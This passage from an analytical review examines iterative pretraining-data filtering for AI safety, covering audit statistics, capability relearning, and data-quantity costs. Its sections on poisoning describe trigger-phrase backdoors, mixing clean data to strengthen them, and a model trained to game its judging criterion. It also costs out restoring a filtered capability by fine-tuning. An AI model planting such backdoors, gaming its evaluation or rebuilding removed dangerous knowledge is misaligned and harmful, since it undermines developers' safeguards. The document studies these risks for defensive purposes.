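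Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, also used an outside judge, a larger language model. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations, each time on 50,000 passages that the previous generation had written. With no filter, a measure of how consistently sentence structure followed meaning peaked at 0.47 within the first three generations and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not sustain this consistency, but keeping the 70% that the larger model scored highest did. This supports informed over random selection, but leaves open whether the judge must be independent, because the researchers did not test a model that selected its own training text.

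### Reweighting by pairwise comparison

In the reweighting scheme that Young suggests as an alternative to deletion, the model decides which document in each pair better exemplifies what a model should learn from. A document's win rate, w, is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Its weight in the next round is proportional to its current weight multiplied by its win rate:

pₙ₊₁(d) ∝ pₙ(d) · w(Mₙ, d),

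where Mₙ is the model at round n. The process comes to rest when all the documents that still have any weight win equally often.

Small differences in win rate build up quickly. Suppose half the corpus wins 60% of its comparisons and the other half wins 40%, and these rates stay fixed. Each round multiplies the ratio of their weights by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and ten rounds multiply it by about 58. The losing half then supplies 1.7% of the training text, down from 50%. If an unweighted run would have shown the model each document about once, roughly 97% of the losing documents would not appear at all.

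The fixed rates assume that each document always faces opponents drawn evenly from the original corpus. If the model instead draws opponents according to their current weights, the worse half meets strong opponents more often each round. If the better half has a 70% chance of winning whenever the two halves meet, the starting rates are the same 60% and 40%, but the ratio reaches about 109 after ten rounds.

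Reweighting also has no natural stopping point. A threshold filter can accept every document, but reweighting compares documents in pairs, and one in each pair must lose even if both are acceptable. Once almost all the harmful text was gone, a model could still rank textbooks above recipes, and further rounds would push out the recipes. A developer could limit the damage by running only two or three rounds, or by counting a comparison between two acceptable documents as a draw.

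### Retraining on curated output

Young compares this proposal with the work of Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setting, a model generates several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance that the user picks a candidate x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a fixed reward that measures how much users like it. When the number of candidates is very large, each round multiplies the probability of x by

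e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's current output).

This has the same form as the reweighting rule, with e^r in place of the win rate. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the rewards still vary. The process therefore continues until only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original relative proportions.

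They illustrated this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the proportions of the ten classes still became more unequal, because the classifier gave higher confidence scores to some classes than to others. A model that scored clearly written documents higher might accidentally reduce the coverage of whole subjects in the same way.

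The proof by Ferbach and colleagues does not apply directly to Young's loop. It covers generated samples and a fixed reward, but Young selects from existing documents and retrains the judge in every round.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, come closer on this point by letting users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. They prove that training only on curated output can then end in many states, each consisting of a single item, and that an item with a large enough early advantage takes over. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats moved the same model towards cats, so the starting point determined the outcome, as in the dialect example.

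Real data can prevent this. When 90% of each training batch came from the original pictures, both runs stayed close to equal proportions. Wei and colleagues also prove that with enough real data, training reaches the same end state from any starting point. However, their sufficient condition limits curated output to less than one part in ten billion of the training data at the preference strength used in the experiment, and to no more than a sixth even with the weakest preferences. The experiment used a tenth, so the theorem does not cover the stability observed there.

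The same remedy would stabilise Young's reweighting. If each round drew half its text from the original corpus, two halves of the corpus with win rates of 0.6 and 0.4 would settle at about 59% and 41% of the weight. But mixing in the original corpus would also bring back the harmful text, which would always keep at least half its original share. To avoid this, the developer would have to mix in only documents that people had already checked.

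### Auditing the final corpus

To check the result of the loop, Young proposes that reviewers read a random sample of the final corpus and use standard statistics to generalize to the rest. The method is sound, but it gives a weak guarantee when harmful documents are rare.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random documents and find nothing harmful. If a share h of the corpus is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − h)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when h is about 0.1%. The 95% upper limit on the harmful share is therefore about 0.1%, so a corpus of ten billion documents could still contain up to ten million harmful ones. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives the general rule that when n cases show no events, the upper limit is 3/n. It warns that finding none does not prove there are none, and advises asking how thorough the search was.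 If reviewers recognised only half of the harmful documents they read, the limit would double to 0.2%.

An audit of this size can show that insults are no longer common. Technical knowledge is harder to rule out, because a model may learn it from a few documents. Reviewers would have to read 30 million documents and find no harmful ones to show, with the same confidence, that a corpus of ten billion contains fewer than 1,000. At a minute each, that would take 500,000 hours. Reading documents one at a time would also miss harm that arises only from combining several harmless ones.

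LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.8 billion links to captioned images, shows how easily rare material can escape notice. The German nonprofit LAION, which created the dataset, filtered it before release, but Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that it still contained hundreds of known abuse images. LAION (2024) checked the links against lists from child protection organisations and found no more than 2,236 suspected links, or 0.000038% of the dataset. A random sample of 3,000 links would have had about a 1 in 860 chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the sample would have needed nearly 8 million links.

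The Stanford Internet Observatory mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material rather than relying on random sampling, so its researchers did not have to view any of the material. LAION used more than 16 million such fingerprints and concluded that current filters alone were not reliable enough. Fingerprint matching finds only what someone has already catalogued. A similar list of known dangerous documents could help with text, but it would miss paraphrases because their fingerprints would be different.

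Reviewers can also use known examples to narrow the search for unknown ones. LAION found that the vast majority of its matches had scored above 0.99 on an existing classifier for unsafe images. It then removed another 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. If all 2,236 suspected links had been in that group, reviewers would have needed to check about 87,000 random entries from it to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with nearly 8 million from the whole dataset.

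An auditor of Young's final corpus could likewise focus on the documents with the highest harm scores, but those scores should come from a model other than the last one used in the loop. Every remaining document has already passed that model's filter, and the harmful ones it missed may be among those it scored lowest.

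## Whether removing documents removes the capability

Safety depends on what a model can do, but even a perfect audit of the final corpus would show only what the model had read. Young's safety gain, S, counts only the harmful documents that a filter has removed. A model might still learn a dangerous subject from the few harmful documents that remain, or piece it together from harmless ones. Someone might also restore the missing ability after training.

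### Documents of unequal weight

S gives every harmful document the same weight. Protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues show that this can be misleading. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the database. Their widest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives, which made up 4.8%. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but it raised the 650-million-parameter model's prediction loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

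If everything the widest filter removes counts as harmful, the narrow filter has a safety gain S of about 0.024, yet it produces more than 60% of the effect. This is probably because retroviruses, the family the unfiltered model predicts best, dominate the human-infecting group. S greatly understates what the narrow filter achieved. S could also overstate a filter's effect, which is more dangerous, if the filter removed nearly every harmful document but left the few that matter most.

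### Small labelling errors

The label-flipping test by Rathi and Radford shows how sharply small errors weaken a filter. Their best token classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens before they flipped any. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on text filtered with the altered labels. If r is the share flipped, the new error rate is

0.11(1 − r) + 0.89r,

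so flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 14.9%.

The compute slowdown on medical text followed a power law in the error rate. If the same law held for missed harmful text alone, halving the amount missed would always multiply the slowdown by the same factor. Raising S from 0.98 to 0.99 would then have the same proportional effect as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, although the second change removes ten times as many documents.

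The experiment cannot confirm this, because the flips went in both directions and scattered the surviving medical tokens evenly across the subject. A real classifier's misses are more likely to cluster, for instance in one medical specialty, which could leave a model competent there but not elsewhere. Some of the 11% may also be errors in the reference labels, which the researchers describe as noisy.

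Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a case where very little text was enough for a basic ability. Radford and colleagues trained it on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and they could still get it to produce basic French.

A larger model may need even fewer examples. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, but only until they can learn from the few samples the filter missed. The experiments on medicine and proteins have not reached such a turning point, but their largest models had only 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

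### Poisoned documents

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus, suggests that the number of harmful documents can matter more than their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger.

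The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

If dangerous knowledge behaved the same way, a larger corpus would need a higher S. Suppose that 1% of a corpus of ten billion documents is harmful and that each round of filtering removes 80% of the remaining harmful documents. Eight rounds would leave 256 of the original 100 million, about enough for the backdoor, and a ninth would leave 51.

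The poisoning result is a serious warning about planted behaviours, but only weak evidence about how much a model would learn from technical text left after filtering. All 250 documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, which takes no skill. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, which again linked a cue to a simple response. Knowledge of virology, by contrast, consists of many separate facts that have to be correct and fit together. If 250 virology papers survived a filter, each might cover a different topic, so the model would see most facts only once.

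The image-generation study *No Safe Dose* found that the share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. Two training sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among 7.94 million images and the other among one million. The model trained on the larger set produced unsafe images in 20.6% of tests, and the model trained on the smaller set did so in 26.2%. With the unsafe share held at 1.2%, shrinking the dataset from 7.94 million to one million images made no statistically significant difference to how often the model produced unsafe images.

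Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the smaller dataset saw each unsafe image about eight times as often. Repetition does not seem to have been the cause, because in a further test, doubling the length of training at a fixed unsafe share raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The conflict with the poisoning result may arise because a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a simple trigger, while a general tendency depends on the overall mix of the data. No experiment has tested both in the same model.

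### When clean data strengthens the poison

A filter that scores documents one at a time assumes that each document has its own effect. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned examples had no effect until they were mixed with clean ones.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained numbers and no German. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Training for longer on only the first 5,000 lists did not produce this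 effect.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model could associate the trace of German with either. Training favours the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation, so the German never appears there. The clean lists contain the same task without the trace, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name is

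L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name.

With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added. With only 50 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data could raise L above about 0.03. The experiments also showed a minimum number of poisoned examples, which for Qwen3-8B was about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

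Harmful behaviour can spread in this way too. In another test, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion used to judge its work after a prompt told it to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under the same prompt, slightly more than the 4.3% without this training. The rate rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the training examples were clean.

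A filter that checks one document at a time would not flag a list of numbers. A developer who tested the suspicious lists by training a model only on them would also wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

Removing some of the poison can make the backdoor stronger. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were. Poison would normally make up far less than 30% of a pretraining corpus, and at low shares, removing more of it weakened the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues mainly fine-tuned small language models, so nobody yet knows whether this happens in pretraining.

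### Harm from harmless documents

Young acknowledges that the analysis treats each document independently and so misses harm that arises from combining documents. In Young's example, a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial might each pass review but could together help someone make something dangerous.

None of these documents belongs to the harmful set, H. Suppose a developer breaks the combination by removing all 20 logistics tutorials from a corpus with 8,000 useful documents. S does not change, because the developer removed no harmful documents, but capability retention falls by 0.25%. By Young's definitions, the removal reduces capability and brings no benefit, even though the model may now be safer.

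Repeated filtering can't create a new combination of documents, because any set that survives was already in the original corpus. But as filtering removes openly harmful text, combinations of documents that look harmless on their own account for more of the remaining risk. Young's suspicion that repeated filtering makes the problem worse by selecting for such documents is therefore only partly right.

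Young considers adding a rule to the constitution under which the filtering model would judge whether a document is harmful in combination with other likely content, but calls this a significantly harder task. Checking every combination is impossible, since a corpus of ten billion documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. A developer could instead start from known dangers, list the knowledge each one requires, and look for the piece that appears in the fewest useful documents.

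In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether language models can combine scattered hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document named the place. Afterwards the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other tests, models worked out the bias of a coin from single flips and the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

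These tests were easier than recovering censored knowledge would be. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Paris and only had to connect the city to a new label, whereas a filter that removed virology would also remove the equivalent background knowledge. The training data also included about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all pointing to the same fact. Even so, the ability was unreliable, and the model failed to learn some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their failures offer little reassurance that newer models would fail too.

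The protein experiments provide some evidence in the other direction. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model mostly lost ability on those families and kept it on the others. It did not readily generalize from the remaining viruses to the missing ones. Models may be better at combining hints about a fact they have nearly learned than at making up for a whole body of missing data.

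### Unsafe images from safe ones

*No Safe Dose* measured how much unsafe output remains after filtering. The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on 7.85 million images that a safety classifier had passed. They tested it on 10,000 prompts, 90% of them meant to elicit unsafe images. The model produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for a model trained on the same collection with its unsafe images left in. By the filter's own labels, S was 1, but unsafe output fell by only about a fifth.

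Some of the remainder probably came from images the filter had missed. When the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, the rate fell to 13.6%. They argue that missed images cannot explain the rest, because the other three classifiers, by majority vote, flagged only 1.0% of the images that the original filter had passed. The main training images were AI-generated, but training on real web images instead raised the rate to 23.1%.

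The researchers suspect that the generator composes unsafe scenes from parts it learned in safe ones. A model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid has most of what it needs for a violent picture. The researchers reached this explanation largely by ruling out others and did not observe the process directly.

Filtering the images did not change what the generator's text encoder had learned, because this component, which turns a prompt into numbers, was trained separately. Replacing a standard encoder with a version trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the unsafe rate from 14.7% to 9.6%. The filtered model's measured unsafe rate also varied from about 9% to 19% across the four classifiers used as judges, although filtering lowered the rate under all four.

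Nudity and sexual content in the output closely followed the share of unsafe training images, but hate and self-harm content had no significant relationship to it. This fits the pattern in language models, where filtering has worked better against specific knowledge than against offensive content.

On the safe prompts, all the models produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, whatever their training data. Filtering reduced unsafe output only when someone tried to obtain it, so a developer who tested only normal use would have measured no safety gain.

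### Restoring what filtering removed

A filtered model can also lose some of its safety later, without any attacker. *No Safe Dose* fine-tuned its cleanest model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, and the model's rate of unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The paper suggests that the model became better at making realistic images of every kind. It was still safer than models trained on more unsafe images and then fine-tuned the same way, but by a smaller margin than before.

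A filtered language model may get the missing information without any training, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous text in the prompt. The more lasting problem is that an attacker can download a model and train it further.

The October 2026 protein study, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and partner institutions, measured how the effect of filtering and the resources needed to undo it change with model size. The gap in ability on viral proteins between filtered and unfiltered models grew with every increase in size because the unfiltered models improved faster.

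The effect was also selective. One test used a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering, to measure how well the models' predictions of how mutations change a protein matched laboratory results. From the smallest models to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. The score on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore reduced the improvement on viral proteins by nearly two-thirds, with almost no effect on the improvement for non-viral proteins.

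Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the ability the largest model had lost to filtering cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The model had trained on about 315 billion tokens, so by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the restoration needed roughly 0.25% to 0.4% of the computation used for pretraining. The cost estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, which is realistic for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

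In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, and the researchers think this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, however, the share shrank as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, and they tested predictions about proteins, which are several steps removed from the ability to cause harm.

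*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that biological models can sometimes regain excluded knowledge quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will resist relearning it.

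In the protein study, models needed data from a particular virus family to become good at predicting that family, so restricting access to the most dangerous data could make the capability harder to recover. This would work only for data that is not already public. For a language model, developers would have to control access to the removed documents as well as delete them from the corpus.

### Adding suppression to filtering

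Filtering keeps a model from learning a subject during pretraining but doesn't make the subject harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi tried to make later learning harder with DETER, a pretraining method that uses some of the removed medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed text.

One experiment compared DETER with three alternatives in models of about one billion parameters: document filtering alone, token filtering, and document filtering followed by RMU, a method for unlearning a subject after pretraining. The table shows how each method changed the model's loss relative to an unfiltered model (higher loss is worse). The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles.

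| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Document filtering alone provided very little resistance, because 100,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel, were enough to restore the capability. Restoring it after DETER took about 20 times as much text. DETER had little effect on performance on general text, but it reduced performance in biology somewhat more than document filtering did.

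Document filtering, RMU and DETER all started from the same filtered corpus, so S and K are identical for the three methods. The differences in resistance come entirely from how the developer trained the model, so counting documents cannot measure them. Testing the finished model would not have revealed them either, since RMU produced the largest loss on medical questions, but undoing its effect took less than a tenth as much text as undoing DETER's.

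DETER's advantage was much smaller in the smallest model, at 113 million parameters, where relearning took three times as much text as with filtering alone. The trend with size is encouraging, but the researchers used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model, so the sizes can't be compared cleanly. When they continued the medical training well past the recovery point, DETER's performance on medical questions converged with token filtering's but stayed worse than document filtering's. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model. DETER makes relearning slower, but an attacker with enough medical text could still succeed.

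### A bound on measured ability

A bound on ability would use test results instead of document counts. Let h(C) be the harmful ability of a model trained on corpus C, measured as its score above chance on the forget domain, and let u(C) be its score above chance on the retain domain. The measured counterparts of Young's S and K are then

S′ = 1 − h(C)/h(D) and K′ = u(C)/u(D),

where D is the unfiltered corpus. In Chen and colleagues' weapons experiment, S′ was about 0.33. In the image study, treating the rate of unsafe output as the harmful ability gives an S′ of about 0.2, although S was 1.

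Counting documents puts no limit on either quantity without an assumption about how ability depends on documents. As a simple illustration, suppose that harmful ability is proportional to the number of harmful documents raised to a power β. Then

S′ = 1 − (1 − S)^β.

If β is 1, removing a given share of the harmful documents removes the same share of the harmful ability. If β is 0.25, each additional document adds less than the one before, so a small remainder supports much of the ability. Removing 90% of the harmful documents would then remove only 44% of the harmful ability. If each round removed 80% of the remaining harmful documents, two rounds would remove at least 90% of the documents, but removing 90% of the ability would take six. The formula treats all harmful documents as interchangeable, which the protein results contradict, and it does not account for harm by combination.

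The entanglement ratio would also need a replacement. If no document were both harmful and useful, and the filter made no mistakes, filtering would remove no useful documents. Useful ability could still fall, because learning one subject can help with another. It could also rise, as it did for the largest filtered protein model on the structure test, where K′ was above 1. To estimate the overlap in ability, a developer would train models at several filtering thresholds and measure how much u falls for a given fall in h.

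The result would be an estimate with a margin of error, and it would apply only to models and tests similar to those in the experiment. The corrected range for document counts describes only the corpus, so it requires no such experiment and holds for any model the developer trains. A developer who needs to know whether a model is safe would still need the measurements.

A safety gain should also be measured at a stated level of attacker effort. Further training doesn't alter the original corpus, so S stays fixed after filtering, but S′ can fall quickly. For the largest protein model, the safety gain measured on viral sequence prediction was substantial at release but disappeared after at most $79 of computing. A bound on S′ at a stated attack budget would capture this drop, and would also include the benefit of DETER raising the cost of an attack.

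## The cost of training on less data

Capability retention, K, does not account for the size of the corpus or whether a deleted document was one of a thousand similar ones. In practice, how much a deletion reduces capability depends on whether the developer has other text to use instead.

Suppose two developers each want to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, and each runs a filter that removes 8% of its text. The first collected 15 trillion tokens and has 13.8 trillion after filtering, so it can still train on 10 trillion without repeating any text. The second collected exactly 10 trillion and has 9.2 trillion left, so it has to train for less time, repeat some text, or find more. K can be the same for both developers, even though filtering leaves only the second short of text.

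The weapons experiment by Chen and colleagues resembles the case where a developer has more text than it needs. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal numbers of examples. This is the right design for testing whether the missing content matters, because a difference in scores cannot come from a difference in quantity. But it doesn't measure how much capability a model loses from training on a smaller corpus, so their finding of no significant loss in other abilities applies only to developers who can replace the text they remove.

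Most developers of English-language models can replace the data that a safety filter removes, because they already discard most of the web for quality reasons. A developer who loses 8% of a corpus to the filter could lower the quality threshold slightly and refill it. Any loss in capability then comes from the difference in training value between the removed documents and the documents that replace them.

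Refilling the dataset works less well when the filter removes text on a subject or in a language that already has little text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives 100 million tokens as a realistic order of magnitude for the amount of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian text in one filtered web corpus. If a safety filter removes harmless Basque text by mistake, adding more English text will not replace it.

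*Deep Ignorance* provides a hint that the choice of replacement matters. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, and the model filtered with the word list alone scored 43.2%. For another filtered model, which scored 44.8%, the researchers replaced the documents discarded from the last phase of training with harmless science text. Its filter also removed fewer documents in that phase, so replacement may explain only part of the difference between the two filtered models.

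### Repeating the text that remains

A developer with no replacement text can train the model on the remaining documents for more than one epoch, or pass through the corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to test how well repeated text substitutes for new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had a final prediction loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for one epoch.

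They summarize their results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. If U is the number of distinct tokens and r the number of repeats after the first pass, then

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−r/15)).

The 15 is a fitted constant. However many times the model sees the text, its effective size never exceeds 16U.

The formula gives a rough price for filtering without replacement. Suppose the developer had planned one pass over the original corpus and repeats the filtered one to reach the same number of tokens. If the removed text was neither better nor worse than the rest, the loss of effective data is as follows:

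| Share of corpus removed | Passes over the rest | Effective data lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.09 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6% |
| 75% | 4 | 7% |
| 90% | 10 | 22% |
| 97.9% | 48 | 68% |

A typical safety filter removes so little data that training on the smaller corpus has a negligible effect on capability. *Deep Ignorance* made up for the removed data by training its filtered models for slightly more than one epoch, matching the 550 billion tokens used to train the unfiltered model.

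The lower rows of the table may be too optimistic, because the formula allows repeated text to become worthless but never harmful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that heavy repetition can make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. A second epoch was still worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

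A fixed corpus also runs out sooner for a larger model. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion. They fit this optimum as

R* ≈ 4.5(U/N)^0.51,

where N is the number of parameters. The total training that still helps is R* multiplied by U, so it shrinks faster than the corpus does. Removing 8% of the text reduces it by about 12%, and removing half reduces it by about 65%. A developer who already trains until repetition stops helping therefore has more to lose from filtering than one who makes a single pass. These models were small, and Chai and Xiong trained them without weight decay, a technique that makes repetition less costly.

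### When unfiltered text wins

Filters that remove most of a corpus can become a disadvantage once a developer has enough computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their measure of a dataset was the lowest loss that any model could reach on it, however large the model or long the training. They applied five common quality filters:

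| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too much duplicated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar filters | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

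The main comparison used a pool of 670 million tokens. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on data from the four looser filters, and more training seemed unlikely to change this. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on data from any of the five filters, given enough training. The lowest loss in the comparison came from a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. The researchers measured loss on three curated or synthetic collections of text, which, if anything, should have favoured the filtered datasets.

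DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 2.1% of the pool is only about 14 million tokens. But when Mohri and colleagues increased it to 100 million tokens, a large enough model with enough training still performed better on the unfiltered pool.

The crossing point, at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text, comes much later in larger pools. For the billion-parameter model and the RefinedWeb filter, it came after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three epochs on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training to reach it. The 80-million-parameter model never reached a crossing point on the largest pool.

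Mohri and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and extrapolated the crossing points to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which covers Common Crawl up to 2023. They made one projection assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four epochs. Both put the crossing point near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

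Both projections arrive at 10³⁰ operations, but they imply very different models. Training on 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters that sees the pool about 42 times, while training for four epochs means a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both projections also extrapolate a trend from pools of up to 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large. The experiments strongly support a crossing point that depends on model size and computation, but the figure of 10³⁰ is very uncertain.

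### Why large models tolerate junk

In a further test, the researchers added random strings of letters and new web pages with their words shuffled to the original text. Small models did worse on these mixtures, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as original text. Shuffling destroys grammar but leaves related words such as "France" and "Paris" in the same document.

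To explain why size matters, Mohri and colleagues use a much simpler model that predicts outputs by multiplying inputs by a matrix. The data come from several tasks, each with its own pattern, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. The rank of the matrix, r, limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If the patterns have strengths σ₁², σ₂² and so on, from strongest to weakest, and there are ρ of them, the lowest possible error is

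σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ρ + noise.

The strength of a pattern reflects both how common its task is and how much it affects the output. Suppose a useful pattern has strength 3 and an unrelated junk pattern has strength 5. A rank-1 model minimizes its total error by learning the junk, which leaves an error of 3 on the useful task. Filtering out the junk would let the model learn the useful pattern instead. A rank-2 model learns both patterns, so filtering would not help it.

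This explains why junk stops hurting a large model, but not why models trained on unfiltered text do better. At rank 2, the model does equally well on the useful task with and without the junk, so the advantage in the experiments must come from something else, such as useful content in the discarded pages. The same argument applies to dangerous knowledge, because a model with enough capacity can learn it without giving up anything else.

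A second simple model in the paper treats a prediction as a vote among similar training examples, so filtering makes answers more accurate only if it removes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. A safety filter could instead remove right answers at a higher rate. Suppose 90% of the text on some biology question is correct, and a filter based on technical vocabulary removes half of the correct text but only a tenth of the incorrect text. The correct share falls to 83%. Adding spare web pages would not necessarily restore that share, since the most reliable sources on a technical subject often use its vocabulary.

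### What this means for safety filters

Mohri and colleagues' results are not direct evidence against safety filtering. Even their loosest filter removed about half of the tokens, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 0.94% and just under a tenth of pretraining documents. Mohri and colleagues also filtered for quality and measured loss on general text. A model that reaches the lowest loss by training on everything has also trained on any weapons research in the web data.

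The results weaken Young's argument that much harmful material can be removed "for free". If a large model can learn from pages with their words in random order, it can probably learn something from an abusive forum post. The loss from removing such posts would still be small if they make up a small part of the corpus. It would matter more for a developer whose model is very large relative to the amount of text available.

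Other studies also find that the best amount of quality filtering depends on computing power. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. A filter that kept the best 10% raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when training covered 128 million examples. Beyond 450 million examples, when the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, training on the unfiltered pool worked better.

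Repetition is only part of the explanation. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept different shares of the ranking. They assumed an unlimited supply of text, so no model saw anything twice. The best share to keep still rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. They fit the trend as

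F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the percentage kept and C the number of training operations.

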